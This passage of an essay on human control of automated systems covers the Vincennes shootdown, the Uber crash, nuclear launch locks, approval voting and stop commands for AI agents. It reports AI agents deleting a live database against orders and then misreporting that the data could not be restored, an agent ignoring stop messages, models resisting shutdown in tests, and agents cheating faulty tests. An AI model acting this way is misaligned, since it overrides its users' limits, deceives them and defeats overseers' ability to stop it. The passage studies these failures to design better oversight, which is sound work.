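On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. All 290 people aboard died, as Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports. The ship had a new radar and combat computer system called Aegis. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate, although many people had at first suspected that it was at fault.

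Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. For much of that time, Captain Will Rogers was directing a gun battle with small Iranian boats. He heard about the aircraft about four minutes before the decision. He turned down a request to fire at 20 miles because the ship had picked up no electronic emissions to confirm the threat. Once the aircraft was within ten miles, he had less than a minute left to decide.

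By then the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. An operator had received a military identification signal early on, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at the Iranian airport. The equipment did not follow a moving target automatically, so it may still have been querying the airport after the airliner left. In the last minute or so, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although that crew member's own screen showed it was climbing. The officer advising Rogers had a console that also showed the climb, but passed the report on without looking at it. Rogers decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

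Doctors on the inquiry suggested that the crew member, certain of an attack, had rejected data that didn't fit. In their reviews of the case, George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, but William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, since the aircraft was heading for the ship and had ignored repeated warnings.

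A glance at a console might have saved the airliner if Crist was right, but accurate data would not have been enough if Crowe was, because the crew treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile until somebody proved otherwise, and nobody had time to. Negative control failed either way. An officer from Crist's command led the inquiry, so its conclusion that Rogers acted reasonably deserves some caution. The finding about altitude is more reliable, because it comes from the ship's data tapes and reflects badly on the crew.

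The design of Aegis was also partly at fault. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude as it changed, and Crowe recommended displaying whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An AI monitor could have the same fault if it records the decisive fact correctly but shows it on a screen that the decision-maker doesn't use.

### The Uber car that waited to brake

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published a timeline of the last seconds, reconstructed from the car's data, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

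| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards its record of her movement at each switch |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
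| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | The operator brakes |

The software could not class Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded to prompt the operator. If it was too late to avoid a collision after that second, the car would not brake hard to lessen the impact.

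Braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented the crash. By a rough calculation, it would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph if the car had reached its maximum permitted braking at once, or to about 35 mph under Uber's limit on how abruptly it could brake. The failure to brake in the previous four seconds mattered more. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

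The operator was looking at a phone and glanced up about a second before the crash. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, and named the distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one.

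Uber strengthened negative control of the brakes to prevent needless braking but weakened positive control, so the brakes did not come on when Herzberg needed them to. A higher alarm threshold can be reasonable when a good backup exists, but the alert gave the operator only 0.2 seconds to respond, far less than drivers in the takeover studies needed on average.

### AI agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing further without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin found out afterwards. It then told him that the data could not be restored, which was wrong.

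No official investigator examined the case, and the account depends mainly on Lemkin's public posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. Nobody published a log of the timing, but a single command can delete a database, so someone watching the screen would probably have been too late to stop it. Negative control would have required a lock that the agent could not open, or a separate test database. Replit later began separating test and live databases automatically. The damage was limited because the deletion was reversible, which Lemkin learned only by trying to restore the data after the agent had said it was impossible.

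In the OpenClaw incident, as at Knight, somebody knew that the system had to be stopped. Knight's staff could not find the right way to stop theirs, while Summer Yue tried the obvious way, which failed.

### Where the time went

| Case | Time to harm | Time to human action | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 9 minutes from the start of the sale to the steep fall | None in time; an automatic pause came after another 4.5 minutes | Negative: the program had no price limit |
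| Knight Capital, 2012 | 89 minutes from the first email to the first bad trades | Another 45 minutes to stop them | Negative, then positive control of the stop |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute to decide | The crew fired within that minute | Negative |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Launch was automatic once a launcher was ready | Nobody aborted the interceptor | Negative |
| Vincennes, 1988 | 7 minutes from detection to the decision to fire | The captain made the mistaken decision, with under a minute left | Negative |
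| Uber, 2018 | 5.6 seconds | 5.6 seconds to steer, 6.3 to brake | Positive control of the brakes |
| Replit, 2025 | Unknown, probably seconds | After the deletion | Negative |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Unknown | When Yue reached the computer | Negative, then positive control of the stop |

A person's presence is therefore weak evidence that anyone is in control. Lack of time explains some of these accidents much better than others. Another minute would probably have saved the Tornado, and might have saved the airliner if someone had used it to check the altitude. Knight had an hour and a half of warnings and then 45 minutes of visible losses, and its staff made things worse during that time. The Uber operator had a few seconds in which an attentive driver could have acted. In Lemkin's case, probably no one had time to intervene, so the protection had to be in place beforehand.

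Removing the person would not have prevented most of these accidents. Without an operator, the Uber car would still have hit Herzberg at about the same speed. The Patriot's automatic mode would have fired at the same two false targets if there had been no crews. The Vincennes is the exception, because its computer had the altitude right and people got it wrong. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so somebody still had to interpret the data.

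### How often automation works

Accident reports are a biased sample because they leave out the times when the automation worked. Patriot's record in 2003 is unusually complete. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were clear successes, the ninth was a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. Crews deliberately let six other missiles go because of where those missiles were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

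Whether two shootdowns is a high error rate depends on the comparison. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. But Patriot engaged eleven targets, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. A pilot would care about the first figure, but the second matters more to a crew member with a minute to decide, because it shows how far to trust the system's recommendation to fire. The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic procedure would be necessary against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to this war, which had over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

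The other systems also worked most of the time. Knight's order router handled at least 1% of all trading in American shares, apparently without another failure on the scale of the one in August 2012. Even during the worst 20 minutes of the Flash Crash, over 98% of the shares traded sold for within 10% of their earlier price. Despite the losses, these figures make it hard to argue that a person should approve every trade.

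Human driving is also dangerous. Crashes killed 36,560 people on American roads in 2018, and in testimony to the Senate the NTSB linked the large majority to human error. It spoke only of automation's potential to reduce that number, because driverless cars had little track record at the time. In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would be expected to have. That is the company's own analysis, and it covers a much more mature system than Uber's test car. For AI agents, no comparable public count exists of the deletions they carry out correctly, so we can't judge from the cases of Lemkin's database and Yue's inbox how common such failures are.

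Accident records also contain little about the harm that caution does. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Friendly pilots were much safer, but the troops below had much less protection. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the change hurt nobody and there was no accident to investigate.

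## Making orders and stop commands hard to forge and hard to block

After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, crews needed the Air Force's permission to fire. Such a rule protects friendly pilots only if nobody can fake the permission, and troops on the ground only if it arrives in time. Any order, including one to stop an AI agent, has the same two weaknesses. Someone without authority may forge it, which defeats negative control, or a fault or an enemy may block it, which defeats positive control. Extra checks make forgery harder, but each one can also delay a genuine order.

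### Checking that an order is genuine

Authentication means confirming that an order comes from the person it appears to come from. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, explains that American missile, submarine and bomber crews cannot use their weapons without a code from outside. The code is sent with the order, so a crew doesn't have it until the order arrives.

The warhead itself has to distinguish a deliberate command from an accident. Two switches called stronglinks block the energy that would set it off, and each lets that energy through only after receiving its own pattern of signals. Engineers choose patterns that lightning and static electricity are very unlikely to produce, and a wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. One stronglink's pattern signals human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon does not store it. The flight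 sensors described earlier control the other stronglink. The design standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation per accident.

The two-person rule guards against misconduct or mistakes by people who handle nuclear weapons. Whenever anyone has access to a weapon, at least two screened people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. Hardware can also enforce the rule. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) gives the example of the Titan II missile, whose two launch switches were too far apart for one person to operate both.

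*The myth of the big red button*, which Wiese wrote for the Air Force, describes the voting system that today's Minuteman missiles use. The two members of a crew turn their keys and switches together to cast one "launch vote", and a launch takes votes from two crews, so one rogue crew cannot launch alone. If a crew tries to block an authorised launch, several other crews can override it. An aircraft can also send the launch command if all the crews on the ground are compromised.

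No such rule binds the president, who can order a launch alone. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, gives the usual arguments for this arrangement. One person decides faster, and if several people had to agree, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing one of them. Feaver told the senators about proposals to have cabinet officials certify some launch orders. The risk that an enemy could block a launch by killing an official is a serious objection if those orders include retaliation. The objection is much weaker for a first strike, when no attack has killed anybody and there is usually more time.

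### The lock set to zeros

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for the American nuclear weapons spread among NATO commands (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) lists enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among the people the locks were meant to stop, and says allies were the original concern. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles, which were based in the United States, until a feasibility study was ready.

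Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, later claimed that the missiles had locks but that everyone knew the combination. He wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros because it worried less about unauthorised launches than about locks getting in the way of a wartime order. He added that the crews' launch checklist included checking that only zeros were dialled in. When Congress asked about this, the military replied that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

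Blair (2015) answered with extracts from old manuals. The 1973 manual says that the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual includes that step. Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 says the command had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability".

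These documents support most of Blair's claim. Before 1977, the crews evidently had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. The evidence that the zeros stayed in place during a launch is less direct, since it rests on a missing step in a checklist and on Blair's memory. The Air Force may have meant something narrower, perhaps that the zeros were a default setting and not a code. The motive has the least support, because the manuals show how crews set the switches but not why.

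Real unlock codes came into use in 1977, partly to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, who would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one crew member nap while the other kept watch. According to Blair, crews had already been sleeping on duty. Requiring an unlock code from outside made up for relaxing the two-person rule.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary when the missiles entered service, believed the locks were working and was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" to hear about the zeros. From a distance, a lock with a code everyone knows looks the same as a good one. A company could end up in McNamara's position if its engineers, tired of delays, saved the approval password in a file the agent can read. This would be another case of the paradox of control. To find such a gap, an auditor has to check both that an action works with approval and that it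 fails without it.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose each approver says yes to 1% of bad orders and fails to say yes to 5% of good ones, perhaps because the approver is asleep or offline. If two approvers must both agree, a bad order gets through 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. But a good order also needs both approvals, so it fails 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. If any two of three approvers are enough, a bad order gets through 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, of the time.

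| Who must say yes | Bad orders approved | Good orders blocked | Average time to approve a good order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 5% | 3 minutes |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% | 4.5 minutes |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% | 1.5 minutes |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 2.5 minutes |

The times assume that everyone starts at once and answers correctly, and that each person's time has the same distribution as in the formula for unresolved alarms, with an average of three minutes.

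Requiring approval from two of three people reduces both kinds of error compared with a single approver, and it is slightly faster because nobody has to wait for the slowest person. However, it takes three people's attention. If they review one after another, approval takes at least six minutes on average, and longer when the first two disagree, which could use up the whole decision window.

Majority voting also makes errors more likely if each voter is usually wrong. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If three such testers voted independently and the majority decided, they would refuse about 5%. If any one of them could refuse for the group, they would refuse about 35%. A company therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are at the particular task before it sets up a vote.

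### Faults that approvers share

The table also assumes that the approvers err independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each approver's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading display, and the rest are still independent.

| Who must say yes | Bad orders approved: independent / a tenth shared | Good orders blocked: independent / a tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 0.01% / 0.11% | 9.75% / 9.3% |
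| Either of two | 1.99% / 1.89% | 0.25% / 0.70% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% / 0.12% | 0.7% / 1.1% |

Bad orders now get past a pair of approvers about eleven times as often. Adding more approvers cannot bring the rate below 0.1%, because the shared cause misleads all of them. The all-zero Minuteman codes were this kind of common-cause failure. The force grew to 1,000 missiles, and a single decision at headquarters would have made every lock useless.

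AI reviewers probably share far more than a tenth of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would have. If each of two reviewers errs with probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

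*chance that both err = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

With *p* at 1% and ρ at 0.56, the result is about 0.56%. The second reviewer would then catch fewer than half of the first one's errors, while an independent reviewer would catch 99%. The 0.56% is only a rough guide, because the correlation might be different for rare and dangerous actions than for ordinary questions about which answer is better.

Larger panels of models help less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together they provided about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors are debatable, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But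 the models shared most of their errors even on items where people largely agreed, and Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Using reviewers from different companies may not solve the problem, because the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel all combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong models with weaker open ones, whose errors overlapped little with those of the strong models. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 independent voters to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). A person, or a simple program that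 checks the requested action against a fixed list, is likely to differ more from an AI reviewer than another AI does.

### Errors that spread between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Vaid forbade them to rig their code to pass it and told them to report if the task was impossible. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

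A shared instruction had a similar effect. When told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who weren't told this and worked in teams with an empty record. A company that gives all its agents the same badly worded instructions may therefore create a common-cause failure before any agent has seen another's work.

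In Vaid's study, the AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". The effect was not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheats were also workers rather than reviewers, so the study doesn't show that AI reviewers corrupt one another. But a reviewer that can read earlier approvals is in much the same position as those workers, and one bad approval could become a precedent for the rest.

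Making reviewers vote before they see anyone else's vote should stop errors from spreading, but it won't remove blind spots they already share. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice, models that had no contact with one another still leaned the same way. If a bad approval gets through, correcting the record helps somewhat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid's record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

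### A stop command for an AI agent

The best voting rule for a stop command depends on how bad a false stop is compared with a missed one. In the earlier monitor example, one alarm in 500 is real, and a missed disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause. Here we also assume that people vote on each alarm with the same error rates as before, and that the agent does no harm while they vote.

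| Who can stop the agent | Expected harm per 500 alarms, if a false stop costs 1 | The same, if a false stop costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One person | 55 | 549 |
| Both of two | 98 | 102 |
| Either of two | 12 | 996 |
| Any two of three | 7 | 22 |

Where a stop is dangerous, as it might be in a hospital, letting either of two people order one does almost as much harm as having no stop command. Where a stop does little harm, letting either person order one is a good rule, and a company with only two people on duty should use it. These figures depend on people answering in time. If the agent could do damage during the vote, the company should let anyone pause it and require a vote only to restart it. Restarting should also require stronger authentication than stopping, because a forged stop usually wastes some work, while a forged restart puts a possibly dangerous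 agent back in action.

How a stop command reaches an AI agent matters as much as the vote to send it. Summer Yue sent stop commands to OpenClaw as messages, which the agent had to read, interpret and obey. Ending the program at the computer worked because it didn't need the agent's cooperation. Some AI models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, which is another reason to have a stop that acts from outside, such as ending the program or cancelling the passwords it uses. Text in an email or web page could also imitate a typed command, whereas a stronglink's pattern is hard to produce by accident.

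An outside stop can still fail if the network is down. One remedy is to let the agent run only while it keeps receiving a signed permission, say once a minute, so that a blocked message stops the agent. Like a warhead lock, this makes inaction the default. However, if one message in a thousand is lost, each agent will halt needlessly about 1.4 times a day. Requiring two missed messages in a row before stopping cuts this to about once in two years, but it can delay a real stop by a minute. That estimate also assumes that messages are lost independently, whereas a network fault that lasts two minutes will halt every agent at once.

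If 60 stop drills in a row succeed, the operator can be about 95% confident that the stop fails less than 5% of the time under the same conditions. The conditions should vary, because drills on a quiet network reveal little about whether the stop will work when the network is overloaded and a thousand agents have to stop together. The drills should also include a stop command from somebody without authority, which should fail. Outsiders may find weaknesses that the operator has come to accept, and the Minuteman zeros are a good argument for reviewers from outside the chain of command. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends independent, periodic reviews of nuclear safeguards, and warns that AI may undermine the assumption that engineers can test a system adequately.

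### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to let an overseer interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for the halt. It also has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police, migration and border work.

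Two checkers should make false matches rarer, but they will also reject more true ones. A second officer who already knows the first one's answer adds much less than one who checks separately. Even separate checkers can make the same error if both see only the two photographs that the software has put side by side.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027 and that the human oversight duties are unchanged. The deadline for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) complains that the EU has only gained time. Many ordinary coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories, so it will mostly remain up to their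 operators whether to provide a working stop command.

THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct would require its models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October, according to The Next Web, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

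The draft code concerns how the model behaves, while Nadella's proposal can work even if the model behaves badly, as long as the stop acts from outside the model. A company needs the outside stop more, because a model trained to respect human control could still lose an instruction, as OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction to ask before acting.

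## Giving authority in advance

Even a stop that works from outside the model needs somebody to order it, and nobody can do that in time when review time is zero or less. Human judgement can then affect the outcome only if somebody exercised it earlier. Predelegation grants the authority in advance, so that people make the decision before the emergency.

Under real-time control, a person judges a case while it is happening. Prior control instead has people decide in advance what a subordinate or a machine may do, by writing rules, setting limits and running tests. They can spend months on this and debate questions that nobody could discuss in an emergency, but they can't examine the case itself because it hasn't happened yet. Prior control therefore works better the more emergencies resemble one another.

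### Eisenhower's instructions

In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised American commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances without asking him. The main condition was that there was no time for a decision by the president or anyone empowered to act in his place. Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* takes its title from this condition. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself, and he asked his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to brief the commanders so that they all understood the letter and spirit of the instructions in the same way. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held such authority.

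Eisenhower had good reason to worry about how commanders would interpret the instructions. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. A first strike based on one general's judgment of Soviet intentions is hard to reconcile with a permission meant for cases where there was no time to ask.

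A later version had a different weakness. Commanders who followed their instructions exactly might have attacked a country that had done nothing, because in some circumstances the instructions provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or nobody could find him. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing them so that commanders could respond against only one of the two, and would not answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

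Feaver and Geers think predelegation is still better than the alternatives. The president keeps legal authority because the advance instructions stand in for orders the president would have given. Writing them costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack. The legal line of succession runs through officials who might be dead, out of contact or unprepared to run a nuclear war. If command passed automatically to the next officer whenever contact failed, two people might each believe they were in charge when contact returned.

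The main drawback is that a commander with this authority must have everything needed to issue a valid order. A lock that needed a code from Washington would defeat the purpose. Crews under the commander therefore can't tell whether an order exceeds the commander's authority, so negative control depends on the integrity of a few people. Authority is also hard to take back. It should return to the president as soon as contact is restored, but Feaver and Geers expect that to be difficult in a fast-moving crisis. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these permissions in 1976, nearly 20 years after Eisenhower granted them. The government has not said publicly whether any remain.

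The case for predelegation was stronger for defensive weapons, such as air-defence missiles with nuclear warheads. These had to be used very quickly, and most would have exploded over the United States and Canada, so an unauthorised shot was less likely to start a war than one that landed on Soviet soil.

### Perimeter

Soviet planners also feared a strike that would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. Podvig describes their answer, Perimeter, as a communication system that used special rockets to send the launch order straight to the silos, bypassing every level of command in between. The system he describes is less automatic than the Dead Hand of popular accounts, a machine that would launch the missiles by itself once the leadership was gone.

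A reserve command post could issue that order only if the leaders had already sent the preliminary command. The post also had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) add in *Out of the Loop* that the system looked for explosions with radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors, and that launch authority then passed to an officer in a protected bunker.

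How much freedom the operators had is unknown. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode. Leaders would have switched it on in a period of threat and told the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support and the system never operated in that mode, so somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch.

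Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call Dead Hand a precedent for automating launch decisions. On Podvig's evidence, it is a better precedent for giving an officer launch authority in advance, because the Soviet leadership considered full automation but did not adopt it. Rendall and colleagues may still be right that automation could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

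Perimeter's conditions were much tighter than Eisenhower's. They included explosions on the ground, so a false radar track could not have met them, whereas Eisenhower's condition that there be "no time to ask" was a matter of opinion. The system may even have strengthened negative control, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

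### The case for automated retaliation

Some analysts want a machine to make the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a 2019 argument by two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time that an attack could wreck the command system before the president responds. If retaliation were certain even then, they reasoned, an enemy would have less reason to attack.

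This argument for positive control has some force for a country with few weapons and a leadership that one strike could kill. It is weaker for the United States, whose submarines can survive an attack and wait. The remaining problem is getting them a valid order, which officers given authority in advance could solve without letting a machine decide.

The objections are mostly about negative control. An automatic system has nobody like Petrov to doubt it. Engineers can't train it on real nuclear wars, because there is almost no data. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selected facts that confirmed what they already believed. Schwartz and Horowitz say this bias contributed to the Soviet alarm over a NATO exercise in 1983. An enemy might also break into the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which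 many players who could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

Language models might be a particularly bad choice for receiving authority in advance. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but argues that fear of AI launching missiles distracts people from more realistic dangers.

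A government might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but a machine would carry it out anyway unless someone had programmed it to account for that.

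Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with a story set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch decision, and in the other an AI system launches automatically.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the British public | 117 British MPs |
|---|---|---|
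| Estimated chance of a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes | 12.3 percentage points higher | No clear difference (about 39% either way) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental strike | Over 13 points higher | No clear difference |

A second public survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording. It again found that automation made the threat more believable, but automation's effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

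In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were both more credible and more effective. The MPs' answers support only the claim about effectiveness. The MPs may have backed away because they felt less sure of their estimates, or because an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for doing so. Everyone surveyed was also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to prove this, which would be difficult because outsiders can't easily see whether software has a hidden override.

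The result is still worrying because it suggests that a government could gain from weakening its own negative control. But few operators of AI agents would gain from a reputation for being unable to stop their agents.

### Reactors and warships

Engineers outside the nuclear forces have long divided work between people and machines according to the time available. In Germany and several other countries, designers of nuclear power stations follow a thirty-minute rule. The safety systems must be able to cope without operator action for the first half-hour after a serious fault, though the operators may act sooner.

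The rule leaves open what operators should be allowed to do during that half-hour. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. Less than three minutes later, operators who had misread the state of the reactor cut the flow back, and part of the core melted. Automatic action protects people only if a confused person can't easily cancel it. But people also need to be able to stop a machine that has gone wrong, so designers have to decide for each action who may override it and when.

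Warships face a much shorter deadline. A missile that skims the sea at nearly the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, so if it first appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away, the crew has little more than a minute. Many ships therefore carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at a missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. The captain exercises prior control by deciding when to make that switch.

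The Phalanx, a ship's anti-missile gun, has been involved in failures on both standby and automatic. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Positive control failed because the crew had left the Phalanx on standby. Negative control failed in 1991, when a Phalanx in automatic mode on the USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy material released by the battleship USS Missouri and several rounds hit the Missouri.

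A reactor's automatic systems respond to physical measurements such as pressure and temperature, and the Phalanx detects small, fast objects heading for the ship. An AI agent's mistakes are harder to measure, since deleting a thousand files may be a disaster or exactly what the owner asked for. Automatic authority therefore suits the parts of AI oversight where trouble shows up clearly in a number, such as the amount of data leaving a network.

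### Cyber defence

Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that nuclear and cyber attacks can both be fast and surprising, and that both involve technology few political leaders understand. But the differences between them made the two writers cautious about predelegation. A missile's origin is clear, whereas the source of a cyber attack may stay uncertain for years. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on the networks of its Central Command and suspected a foreign intelligence service, but could not establish who was responsible. Cyber attacks also do far less damage than nuclear weapons, which weakens the case for accepting the risks of predelegation.

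Any authority given in advance to respond to cyberattacks should probably cover defence only. A defender can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, and blocking something harmless by mistake mainly harms the defender, whereas retaliating against the wrong country could start a conflict. System administrators can already protect their own networks, so much of this advance authority already exists, though it isn't called predelegation.

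One of their reasons for caution has weakened. They pointed out that most cyber operations move at human speed, through many steps at which defenders can catch them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work and, at its busiest, made thousands of requests, often several per second. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The attacks still had steps at which defenders could catch them, but many went by too fast for a person to review, and models have improved since. This strengthens the case for automatic blocking but not for automatic retaliation, because a faster attack is no easier to trace.

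### A standing rule for an AI agent

A company that wants an agent to act in an emergency can write a standing rule with six parts: trigger, permitted action, limits, expiry, reporting and revocation. Suppose an intruder gets into the company's network at night and can copy the whole customer database in six minutes. Software needs one minute to detect and confirm the copying, and the engineer on call needs eight minutes to reach a keyboard. Review time is 6 − 1 − 8, or minus three minutes, so if the agent has to ask the engineer first, the intruder will have time to copy the whole database.

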